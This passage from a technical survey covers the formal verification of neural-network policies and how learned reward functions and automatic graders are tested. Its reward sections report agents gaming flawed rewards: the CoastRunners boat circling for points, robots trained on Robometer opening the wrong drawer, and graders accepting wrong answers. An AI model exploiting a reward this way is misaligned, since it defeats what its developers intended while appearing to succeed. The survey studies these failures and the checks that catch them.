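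Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never announce "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. Proving a different property for 41 networks took 394,517 seconds, about four and a half days, and the prover timed out on the other four. The prover also found an input for which a network's advice differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to remove it by retraining.

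ACAS Xu is now a standard exercise in an annual competition for provers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three provers settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved that the property held in 139 and found violations in 47. The time limits add up to about six hours, whereas the runs Katz and colleagues completed on a similar set took about ten days. Some of this improvement comes from faster hardware.

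The table shows the results of the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound. All the networks except ACAS Xu classify images, and for these the verifier checks whether a small change to an image can change the network's classification.

| Network | Parameters | Questions | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 |
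| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a question is to answer. Some of the VGG-16 questions allow a change to only one pixel, which probably leaves most of the network's ReLUs in the same state. The questions about the vision transformers and the two smaller kinds of image classifier came from the α,β-CROWN team itself, which had removed any that a simple method could answer.

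Provers can have bugs. In the main part of the competition, eight of the 13 gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such result and an early prototype had 955. A tester can check a reported violation by running the network on the counterexample, but has to trust the prover when it reports a proof. Ladner and colleagues would like provers to produce proofs that a separate program can check, but they describe this as a longer-term goal.

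### Following every episode at once

To prove a property of a whole episode, a prover can begin with a set of possible starting states. At each step, it bounds the actions the policy could choose anywhere in the current set, then uses the equations of motion to bound the next states, giving what is called a reachable set. If no reachable set overlaps the unsafe states, no episode that begins in the starting set can fail within the time covered.

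The bounding errors accumulate. Suppose a car starts 10 to 10.5 metres from a wall and covers half of the remaining distance in each step, so it never reaches the wall. A prover that bounds the distance and the movement separately gets these results:

| Step | True distance (m) | Computed distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 to 10.5 | 10 to 10.5 |
| 1 | 5 to 5.25 | 4.75 to 5.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 to 2.63 | 2 to 3.13 |
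| 3 | 1.25 to 1.31 | 0.44 to 2.13 |
| 4 | 0.63 to 0.66 | −0.63 to 1.91 |

By the fourth step, the computed range includes negative distances, which would mean a collision. Provers reduce this error by writing the position and the action as formulas in the same variables, and by splitting the set of starting states.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four verification tools on 12 control tasks. In one task, a robot has to avoid an obstacle and be at its goal after six seconds. One of the tools, CORA, took 412 seconds to prove this for a controller trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. It took 2.3 seconds for a second controller, whose training used sets of states instead of single states. Another tool, JuliaReach, succeeded only with the second controller. An undecided result is therefore weak evidence that a policy is unsafe, and developers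 who want a proof can choose a training method that makes the policy easier to verify.

In another task, a controller trained by reinforcement learning steers a spacecraft towards a second one while keeping to a speed limit that depends on the distance between them. Simulations suggested that the controller works, but no tool could prove that it does from every required starting state. The tool JuliaReach succeeded after Sasaki and colleagues halved the range of starting velocities. For a version of Cart Pole, another tool, CORA, produced a proof only after the team cut each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its length, which leaves less than 3% of the original combinations.

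### Rules about the order of events

Some rules depend on what happened earlier in the episode, such as "do not open the door until you have the key". Linear temporal logic expresses these rules with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until":

$$\neg\,\text{door}\ \ \mathsf{U}\ \ \text{key}$$

The robot's position alone doesn't show whether it may open the door, so a program translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that keeps track of the relevant events. Its three states here are "no key yet", "has the key" and "rule broken". The prover pairs each state of the environment with each state of the automaton to form a product automaton. A grid of 100 squares gives 300 pairs, and the prover checks whether the robot can reach one that contains "rule broken".

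The formula also requires the robot to get the key eventually, so the prover checks for loops in which the robot could continue forever without getting it. Marzari and colleagues warn that the product can be exponentially larger than the original system, which makes the method impractical for complex environments or long episodes.

### Calculating the probability of failure

In a random environment, failure may be possible but very unlikely. Probabilistic model checking calculates its probability from the transition probabilities, without sampling any episodes. Let pₛ be the chance of eventually failing from state s under policy π. It is 1 if s is itself a failure and 0 if failure is impossible from s. For every other state,

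$$p_s = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, p_{s'}$$

Suppose that at each step a robot in a corridor has a 0.90 probability of reaching its goal, a 0.08 probability of staying where it is and a 0.02 probability of falling down the stairs. The probability p that it eventually falls satisfies p = 0.02 + 0.08p, so p is about 2.2%. This calculation covers every possible sequence of events, however rare. But if the probability of falling is really 0.04 per step and that of reaching the goal is 0.88, the answer should be 4.3%. The calculation also needs a manageable number of states, and ten variables with 100 values each give 10²⁰ states.

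### Barrier functions

Reachable sets usually cover a fixed number of steps, while a barrier function can prove safety for an episode of any length. It assigns a number B to every state and has to meet three conditions:

- B is at least 0 in every starting state.
- B is negative in every unsafe state.
- From any state where B is at least 0, the policy leads only to states where B is at least 0.

Together these conditions mean that the agent can never reach an unsafe state. For a car at distance d from a wall, with speed v and maximum deceleration b, a suitable function is the distance that would be left after an emergency stop:

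$$B = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

With b = 5 m/s², a car 12 metres away and travelling at 10 m/s has B = 2. At 8 metres and the same speed, B is −2 and the car can no longer stop in time. The third condition holds if the policy always brakes fully before B falls below 0. Lyapunov functions are similar, but are used to prove that a system settles at a target.

For more complicated systems, researchers may not know a suitable formula. They can then train a second network to act as the barrier function and use a prover to check the conditions throughout the state space. The 2026 competition included 12 such checks for systems with two to six state variables. Three provers settled all of them, proving six and finding violations in the other six, so researchers can't rely on a learned barrier function until a prover has checked it.

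Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, look for barriers by measuring how quickly neighbouring episodes move apart. If the highest rate of separation in a region is σ, two episodes that start a distance δ apart are at most δe^(σT) apart after T steps. High rates around an obstacle suggest that the policy steers away from it. But they calculate the rate only at points on a grid, and it could be higher between them. Their method can show where an agent comes too close to danger or gets stuck, but it doesn't prove that the three conditions for a barrier function hold.

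### Shields

A shield checks the agent's actions while it is running and replaces the unsafe ones. With the barrier function above, the shield would let the car accelerate only if B would still be at least 0 at the next check, and would make it brake otherwise. Checking only whether the next action causes a crash would not be enough, because a car travelling at 10 m/s won't hit a wall 8 metres away within the next half second but is already too close to stop in time.

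The proof concerns the shield and the car's motion, so the policy can be any size. However, an overcautious shield may keep the car from ever arriving. According to Marzari and colleagues, researchers have demonstrated shields mainly in small environments with discrete states.

The methods need different information about the environment:

| Method | What the tester has to know |
|---|---|
| Proof about one decision | The observations that can occur in the situation |
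| Reachable sets | The equations of motion and the limits of any disturbances |
| Product automaton | Every state and every possible transition |
| Probabilistic model checking | The same, with the probability of each transition |
| Barrier function | Limits on the motion that hold in every state, such as the weakest braking |
| Shield | The same limits, with accurate measurements while the agent runs |

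### Certificates that allow some unsafe inputs

Probabilistic certificates give a weaker guarantee, such as that at least 99.9% of a set of inputs is safe, with a stated level of confidence. Marzari and colleagues describe one method, PT-LiRPA, that adds probabilities to linear bounds and doesn't assume a particular type of sensor noise.

Related methods find which inputs are unsafe, so that developers can collect more training data for those inputs or build a shield around those states. On a network for vertical collision avoidance, an exact method needed 6,352 seconds to find all the unsafe inputs. A probabilistic method, ε-ProVe, covered 90.5% of them in 0.65 seconds, with an error of 0.02%.

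A policy certified as safe for 99.9% of its possible inputs may still act dangerously on the remaining 0.1%. Those inputs may also make up more than 0.1% of the ones it receives in use, because some sensor readings occur far more often than others.

### Does a proof about a model show that the agent is safe?

A common objection to formal verification is that a proof covers only the model and the property that someone wrote down. In the ACAS Xu work, for example, Katz and colleagues chose a property that was too strict. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The prover found violations in 35 networks, but these turned out to be acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice. A property that is too weak is harder to notice because the proof succeeds. A network that never announces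 "clear of conflict" may still recommend a turn in the wrong direction, and Katz and colleagues left open whether following the advice prevents collisions.

Sasaki and colleagues include a task that addresses this question for VerticalCAS, a related system that tells a pilot to climb or descend. In one scenario, the aircraft starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second. Three tools proved that it stays out of the danger zone for ten seconds if the pilot always chooses the middle one of the permitted accelerations. With the same networks and equations, two of those tools found a violation if the pilot always chooses the worst one.

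The result can also depend on assumptions about timing. Three tools proved that a controller updating its action every 0.05 seconds brings a pendulum into the required range. A fourth tool modelled the same controller as reacting continuously and found a violation.

Supporters of formal verification reply that sampling cannot cover every input. Katz and colleagues make this argument about ACAS Xu, which earlier certification work had tested in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Trying 100 values for each of a network's five inputs would take 10 billion tests, and a fault could still lie between the tested values.

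The reply is convincing for inputs within the model, but the objection is about what the model leaves out. More simulated runs don't answer it either if they rely on the same assumptions about pilots or brakes. If a wet road halves the deceleration to 2.5 m/s², the car 12 metres from the wall has B = −8 instead of 2, and neither the proof nor a million simulated stops on dry ground would apply. Developers therefore have to test the assumptions, for example by measuring braking distances on wet roads.

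### What remains infeasible

The controllers in Sasaki and colleagues' whole-episode tasks have at most 1,000 neurons, and the provers have exact equations for everything the controllers act on. The proofs for VGG-16 (138 million parameters) concern a single answer about slightly altered versions of a given picture. No prover in either competition came close to proving that a network the size of VGG-16 drives safely for a whole journey.

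Cameras cause a further problem because nobody can write down the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. One approach is to add a second network that generates images from a few numbers. Ladner and colleagues include such a task, in which a controller uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that vary the appearance of the scene. Nine provers settled all 60 questions about it. However, these results cover only images that the generator can produce. If it never produces an image of a vehicle on the taxiway, the results don't apply to that situation.

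Policies with a memory add another difficulty, because the prover has to determine which memory contents a real sequence of observations could produce. If it allows too many, it reports violations that can never happen. Marzari and colleagues also list unknown or changing environments, groups of interacting agents and transformers as open problems. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain operations that don't divide into linear cases as ReLUs do, and their input varies in length.

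The competition's language task shows how far provers are from verifying a full language model. A language model turns a sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a separate network with about 4,000 parameters uses them to classify the sentence, for example as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot. Two provers settled all 1,080 questions about the small network, with 418 proofs and 662 violations, but no proof covered the language model.

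For an agent that runs commands on a computer, a proof about whole episodes would also need a model of every program the agent can call. It is more realistic to verify the code that decides which commands the agent may run, because that code is ordinary software and can block a forbidden command whatever the language model writes.

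## How is a reward function checked?

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

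The agent was excellent when judged by its average return. OpenAI had put the game into an internal benchmark, assuming that the score would reflect finishing the race.

The CoastRunners reward was a simple rule that someone had written by hand. Developers can also train a neural network to produce the reward, using demonstrations, people's choices between pairs of episodes, or camera images. Such a reward is as hard to read as a neural-network policy. (Graders for language models, such as test suites, have their own problems, which the next section covers.)

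### Training a policy and watching it

The usual check is to train a policy on the reward and see how it behaves. If it behaves badly, the reward may be wrong, or the training may have failed. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that a policy can also behave well when the reward is wrong. Suppose a user likes outcome A best, then B, then C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, which the user likes least.

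Gleave and colleagues tested learned rewards in PointMaze, a simulated task in which a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. One method they tested, AIRL, learns a reward from expert demonstrations while training a policy. Two variants of it produced policies with returns of −5.4 and −5.1 under the true reward, about as good as a policy trained on the true reward itself (−5.2). But new policies trained from scratch on the two learned rewards had returns of −27 and −31. The learned rewards were apparently reasonable only for the moves that the first policies happened to make.

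Training a policy for every candidate reward is also slow, so researchers have looked for ways to compare two rewards directly. This first requires knowing when two rewards that look different are equivalent.

### Reward shaping

A car that receives a reward only when it reaches its parking slot may take a very long time to find the slot by chance. Developers often add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. The developer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds this to the reward for moving from s to s′:

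$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

For the car, Φ could be minus the distance to the slot. With γ = 1, driving from 10 metres away to 8 adds 2 to the reward, and driving back subtracts 2.

Over an episode of T steps, the additions sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential between the first and the last appears twice, once with a plus and once with a minus. If γ is below 1, the potentials are bounded and the task goes on indefinitely, the first term shrinks to zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the episode started. Shaping therefore changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. In tasks that end, the developer should set the potential of all final states to zero, or the first term could favour some endings over others.

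Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change the best policy either. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other kind of addition can make a worse policy optimal, unless the developer knows more about the environment.

DeepMind (2020) describes the targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward that was not based on a potential. With γ = 1, potential-based shaping rewards sum to zero over any loop that returns the boat to the same state, but each lap of the lagoon earned the points for three targets. If the potential had been the distance covered along the course, the boat would have lost on one side of the circle whatever it gained on the other.

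### EPIC: a distance between two rewards

Subtracting one reward function from another is a poor way to compare them. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) note in *STARC* that a reward multiplied by a million is far from the original by this measure, although both rank all policies identically. A tiny reward and its negative are very close, but rank all policies in opposite orders.

The EPIC distance of Gleave and colleagues avoids both problems. It takes three steps:

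1. Canonicalise both rewards, which means converting each to a standard form that removes any shaping.
2. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen collection of transitions, called the coverage distribution.
3. Convert the correlation into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Multiplying a reward by a million doesn't change the distance, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

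The standard form of a reward R is

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\bigr]$$

where S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn independently at random. Raising the potential of s lowers the reward of every transition that leaves s by the same amount. It lowers the average of those rewards just as much, and since the formula subtracts that average, the change cancels. The term for s′ works in the same way, and the last term removes any constant added to all rewards.

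In a simple example, a car can be in only two places, the lane and the slot, and can move to either at each step. The true reward gives 1 for every step that ends in the slot. The shaped reward adds a term based on a potential of 10 for the slot and 0 for the lane, with γ = 0.9. The entry reward gives 1 only for driving into the slot from the lane, so the best policy under it is to drive in and out forever.

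| Move | True | Shaped | Entry | True, canonical | Shaped, canonical | Entry, canonical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane to lane | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.275 |
| Lane to slot | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.275 |
| Slot to lane | 0 | −10 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.225 |
| Slot to slot | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.225 |

For example, the shaped reward averages 5 for moves from the lane, −5 for moves from the slot and 0 overall. The canonical value of moving from lane to slot is therefore 10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 − 0 = 0.5.

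The canonical forms of the true and shaped rewards are identical, so their distance is 0. The true and entry rewards have a correlation of about 0.1 and a distance of 0.67. Without the conversion to canonical form, the distances would have been 0.38 for the harmless shaped reward and 0.46 for the harmful entry reward, too small a difference to be of much use.

EPIC can also distinguish rewards that lead to the same behaviour in one environment but not in another. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards for a small grid with a cliff. If the agent always moves where it intends to, both rewards have the same optimal policy, so training agents on them and watching the results would suggest that the rewards are equivalent. However, their EPIC distance is 0.27. On slippery ground the optimal policies differ, because one reward makes a detour away from the edge worthwhile.

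### The regret bound and what it assumes

Regret is the return lost by following the best policy for the wrong reward. Gleave and colleagues prove that if π_A is optimal for reward A and π_B for reward B, then

$$G_A(\pi_A) - G_A(\pi_B) \ \le\ \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A, R_B)$$

Here G_A is the expected return under reward A, and ‖R_A‖₂ measures the size of its rewards. K depends on how well the coverage distribution represents the transitions that the optimal policies make. If a transition makes up 10% of either optimal policy's transitions at a given time step but only 1% of the coverage distribution, K must be at least 10. The basic theorem also assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the policies are optimal, which trained policies seldom are.

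The bound guarantees that regret approaches zero as the distance does, but it is not very informative at larger distances. In the parking example, K is 4 and the bound for the entry reward is more than 300, although no policy there can lose more than 10. The actual regret from the lane is about 4.7.

Gleave and colleagues measured how far each reward was from the true one, using random movements in the original maze. They then trained policies on each reward, both in that maze and in one with the wall moved. The table gives the distances and the policies' returns under the true reward.

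| Reward | EPIC distance | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Learned rewards with a small distance also tended to have good policies in both mazes. Gleave and colleagues designed another reward, Mirage, to make the method fail. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot behind the wall, where it is higher than the reward at the goal. Random movements rarely reach that spot, so the distance measured with them is small. It was even smaller with movements from an expert policy (0.00005). A mixture of the two reached the spot often enough to raise the distance to 0.40.

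EPIC also needs a reference reward to compare against. Benchmarks supply the true reward, but developers learn a reward because they don't have the true one. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and trusting the largest group that agrees. That seems reasonable if the methods make independent mistakes, but rewards learned from the same flawed data could agree and all be wrong.

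### Moves that never happen

EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so it evaluates a reward on moves that the environment may not allow. Gleave and colleagues chose this because a move that is impossible in training may become possible later. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, object that a learned reward is never trained on such moves. For a move in which a home robot teleports across the room, the reward network's output is arbitrary, but EPIC still includes it in the average.

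Their own distance, DARD, keeps the structure of EPIC's formula but draws the next state from a model of the environment, so nearly all the moves it uses could happen. They tested both distances in two simulated tasks. In Bouncing Balls, an agent crosses a space full of moving balls, and in Reacher, a robot arm has to touch a target. One reward came from labels and another from preferences.

| Task and reward | EPIC distance | DARD distance | Return after training |
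|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls, labels | 0.69 | 0.03 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls, preferences | 0.70 | 0.11 | 10.8 |
| Reacher, labels | 0.18 | 0.05 | 82.3 |
| Reacher, preferences | 0.17 | 0.06 | 32.8 |

A policy trained on the true reward earned a return of 9.6 in Bouncing Balls and 82.4 in Reacher. Measured by EPIC, both learned rewards in Bouncing Balls were nearly unrelated to the true one, although they produced good policies. In Reacher, the worse learned reward was slightly closer to the true reward under EPIC than the better one. DARD ranked the learned rewards correctly in both tasks, but in Reacher the distance was 0.05 for a reward that worked and 0.06 for one that lost more than half the return. A developer with only one learned reward could not have told from a distance of 0.06 that the reward was faulty.

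DARD assumes that the environment will keep working as it does in the model. Wulfe and colleagues give no regret bound for it, and they found it unsuitable for tasks in which neighbouring moves earn nearly the same reward, such as controlling a robot in very short time steps, because noise in the learned reward then dominates the comparison.

### Why low error on the data is not enough

A learned reward can be accurate on both its training data and a held-out test set and still be dangerous to optimise. Skalse and colleagues explain that optimising a reward changes which situations the agent meets, and the reward may be wrong in the new ones. Mirage, an extreme case, had close to zero error on data from the expert, but a policy trained on it did about as badly as one trained on the worst AIRL reward. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite a general result by Fluri and colleagues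 (2025) that low prediction error need not mean low regret after optimisation.

STARC, the family of distances that Skalse and colleagues propose, is meant to give stronger guarantees. It also begins by removing shaping, but it removes a second harmless difference as well. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. A reward of 0 for the first and 2 for the second gives the same expected return as a reward of 1 for both, whatever the policy, and a STARC distance treats the two as equal. EPIC may not. One way to compute the standard form is to pick any policy π and calculate

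$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\bigl[R(s,a,S') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\bigr]$$

where V^π(s) is the return that π can expect from state s, and S′ follows the environment's real transition probabilities. The tester then divides each standard form by its size and measures how far apart the results are.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret. A small distance guarantees low regret, while a large one means that some policy that looks like an improvement under one reward would be a substantial loss under the other. The upper bound covers every pair of policies, so it also applies when training stops before reaching the optimum. They show that EPIC provides neither bound on this kind of regret. Any other distance with both bounds can differ from STARC only by constant factors.

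Gleave and colleagues argued that no distance between reward functions could bound regret from below in every environment, since in some environments the agent's actions make no difference. STARC's lower bound is compatible with this because it applies to one environment at a time. If a road becomes slippery, for example, the transition probabilities change and the distance has to be recalculated. The theorems also assume finitely many states and actions, and the tester still needs the true reward function.

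### Ranking whole episodes

A person who can't write down the true reward can often say which of two episodes went better. The trajectory alignment coefficient makes use of this ("trajectory" is another word for the course of an episode). The tester takes a set of episodes with the same starting state, ranks them by their return under the reward, and compares that with a person's ranking. The measure of agreement is Kendall's tau:

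$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Four episodes make six pairs. If the two rankings order one pair differently, τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The check works for both hand-written and learned rewards. For CoastRunners, comparing one episode of circling with one finished race would have shown the problem, provided the tester had thought to record the circling.

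*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, September 2026) used the coefficient to judge rewards written with the help of language models. The study used a known true reward in place of the person and ranked 500 episodes per task. In one task, the agent gives insulin to a simulated diabetes patient. A language model wrote the reward for this task from a very detailed description, which another model had produced from the true reward's code. This reward had a coefficient of 0.21, meaning it put only about 60% of the pairs of episodes in the right order.

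The new method has a language model compare imagined outcomes, such as fewer dangerous glucose levels at a higher cost, and fits the reward to the model's choices. Given the same description, it reached 0.84, or about 92% of pairs. In one traffic-control task, however, writing the reward directly scored 1.00 and the new method 0.97. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not train policies on these rewards, because training in such environments is resource-intensive. They argue that the coefficient is a strong measure in its own right because it considers how a reward ranks all episodes, not only the best ones. But this is also a weakness when predicting what an agent will learn. If a reward ranks 499 episodes correctly but puts the worst of all 500 first, only 499 of the 124,750 pairs are out of order and τ is still 0.99, yet training would push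 the agent towards that worst episode. The 500 episodes also came from policies trained on the true reward, so they were unlikely to include behaviour that only a faulty reward would encourage.

### Looking inside a learned reward

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) examined which parts of an image a learned reward responds to. They used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect the output when altered. A map only suggests an explanation, so they tested each explanation with counterfactual inputs, handmade images that might never occur in the task.

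Michaud and colleagues first used a small grid in which the agent earns 1 for covering a goal block. The learned reward was accurate on the training data. But detecting that the agent has covered a goal requires the image from before the move, which shows where the goal was, and the saliency map showed that the network hardly used that image. They guessed that it had learned a different rule, which outputs 0 if a goal is visible after the move and 1 if none is. As that rule predicts, the output was close to 1 when they removed the goal from the image altogether, and close to 0 when there were two goals and the agent had just reached one of them.

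In the Atari game Seaquest, the learned reward function depended mostly on the score display, which changes at the moment the player earns a point. In Breakout, the score updates one step later and so didn't help predict the reward, and the learned function depended on the ball instead.

These discoveries did not predict how well a policy would do. In a grid with two goals, the faulty reward gave wrong values but still trained a policy almost as good as the true reward did. An agent trained on the Seaquest reward earned 712 with the score visible and 540 with it hidden. Agents trained on the true reward also did worse when the score was hidden, falling from 1,746 to 934. Michaud and colleagues point out that the grid reward would fail badly if the environment contained an object that removes all the goals, because the agent would learn to seek it out. Inspection is good at producing warnings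 like this, which a tester can turn into scenarios, but it doesn't show which ones matter for the task.

### CriticHack: optimising a policy against the reward

Robot developers increasingly use networks to score, from camera images, how well a robot has followed an instruction. They commonly check that the network scores successes above failures and that the robot's success rate rises during training. Luo and colleagues showed in *CriticHack* that a reward can pass both checks while the robot learns to act on the wrong object.

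In the main task, a simulated robot arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The researchers began with a policy that already succeeded in 17% of episodes and trained it further, with 5,040 episodes per training run. In some runs, the reward was the score from Robometer, a general-purpose reward network that received eight images of each episode. In others, it was the score from a second network, RoboReward-8B, and in the rest it was the simulator's measurement of task progress. After training, the researchers ran each policy from 512 starting configurations and read the outcome from the simulator, which the reward networks had no access to. An episode counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot pulled open the upper drawer and didn't complete the task.

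| Reward used for training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 17% | 14% |
| Simulator's measurement | 31% | 16% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23% | 26% |

All five training runs on Robometer increased both successes and wrong-drawer failures, so a developer who watched only the success rate would have seen only the improvement. Wrong-drawer failures also rose on a real robot arm, from 8% of 120 trials to 24% after training on Robometer and to 10% after training on the simulator's measurement.

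The check on fixed data missed the problem because most failures are easy to recognise. If one success and one failure are drawn at random from the initial policy's episodes, Robometer gives the success the higher score 85% of the time. When the failure is a wrong-drawer one, that falls to 54%, little better than a coin toss. But wrong-drawer episodes made up only 17% of the failures. In most of the others the robot achieved very little, and Robometer ranked those correctly about 91% of the time:

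$$0.17 \times 0.54 + 0.83 \times 0.91 \approx 0.85$$

Luo and colleagues also explain why training makes the wrong-drawer failures more common. Training of this kind typically seeks a high score with a penalty for moving away from the initial policy π₀. The ideal solution makes each episode τ more or less frequent according to its score r:

$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

When β is large, the penalty is strong and optimisation is weak. A type of outcome then becomes more frequent exactly when its average score is above the average of the episodes it can replace. In the drawer task, the overall average was 0.32, while successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61. Both therefore became more frequent, and episodes in which the robot did little became less frequent. The wrong-drawer failures increased even though Robometer scored them slightly lower than successes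 on average.

A developer can therefore check a reward function before training by running the initial policy for 120 to 512 episodes, labelling the outcomes, scoring them and comparing the averages. Luo and colleagues tried this on a second task, in which the robot must stack a red cube and leave a decoy cube alone. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so it stacked the decoy in place of the target, and the check compared the average scores for stacking each cube. In one arrangement, the decoy averaged 0.67 and the target 0.55. They predicted that training would make the error more common there but not in two other arrangements. Stacking the decoy rose from 20% to 69% of episodes in the first arrangement and fell from 18% to 0% in each of the other two. Across both tasks, the check was right in all nine cases, seven of which they had predicted before training.

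They then repaired the reward. After each simulated episode, they put every object that the instruction didn't mention back where it had started, rendered the images again and gave the new images to Robometer. Because these showed the upper drawer in its starting position, the average score of the wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Policies trained this way succeeded in 31% of episodes and opened the wrong drawer in 16%, about the same as with the simulator's measurement. A simpler rule, giving no reward whenever another object moves, failed because the arm often nudges the other drawers in successful episodes too. The repair needs a simulator for training, but the resulting policies also worked better on the real arm.

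The evidence covers two tasks. The check also depends on the tester naming the wrong outcome in advance. If the robot had a rare way of earning a very high score, such as blocking the camera, the low average score of the "other" failures would hide it. Strong optimisation makes this more serious because it favours the highest-scoring episodes, however rare they are at first. In two further drawer experiments, training concentrated on the top-scoring behaviour, wrong-drawer failures became dominant, and the success rate fell.

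## How are the automatic graders that reward language models tested?

When developers use reinforcement learning to teach a language model mathematics or programming, the reward usually comes from an automatic check of each response. This method is known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and one round of it goes as follows:

1. The model writes several responses to the same task, for example eight.
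2. A verifier gives each response a reward of 1 if it accepts the response and 0 if it rejects it.
3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. It makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

If three of the eight responses pass, the average is 0.375, so each pass counts as +0.625 and each failure as −0.375. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that task.

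The verifier can be an answer checker, which compares the final answer with an answer key; a test suite, which runs the program the model has written; or a model judge, a second language model that reads the response and gives a verdict. All three make mistakes, and *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of them.

### Two error rates

A verifier's false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that it accepts, and its false-negative rate is the share of correct responses that it rejects.

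Answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, such as "0.5" when the key has "1/2". Model judges tend to accept too many wrong answers. In one reviewed study, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the correct responses to the MATH-500 mathematics problems and accepted no wrong ones. A model judge rejected 16.2% of the correct responses and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, worked out what such errors do to training if they depend only on whether the response is correct. Let r be the reward a perfect verifier would give, r̃ the actual reward, ρ₀ the false-positive rate and ρ₁ the false-negative rate. Then

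$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r] = \rho_0 + (1-\rho_0-\rho_1)\,r$$

With a false-positive rate of 0.10 and a false-negative rate of 0.20, a wrong response earns 0.10 on average and a correct one 0.80. The model learns from the difference, which shrinks from 1 with a perfect grader to 0.70. The constant ρ₀ has no effect because the algorithm subtracts the group's average. Learning is therefore weaker but still favours correct responses. If the two rates add up to 1, the reward doesn't distinguish correct responses from wrong ones, and if they add up to more than 1, training favours wrong responses. By this measure, the rule-based checker on MATH-500 keeps 90% of the signal and the model judge 50%.

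A low false-positive rate can still mean that many rewards go to wrong responses. If 200 of 1,000 responses are correct, a verifier with the rates above accepts 160 correct responses and 80 wrong ones, so a third of the rewards go to wrong responses.

If developers know both rates, they can correct the reward:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}$$

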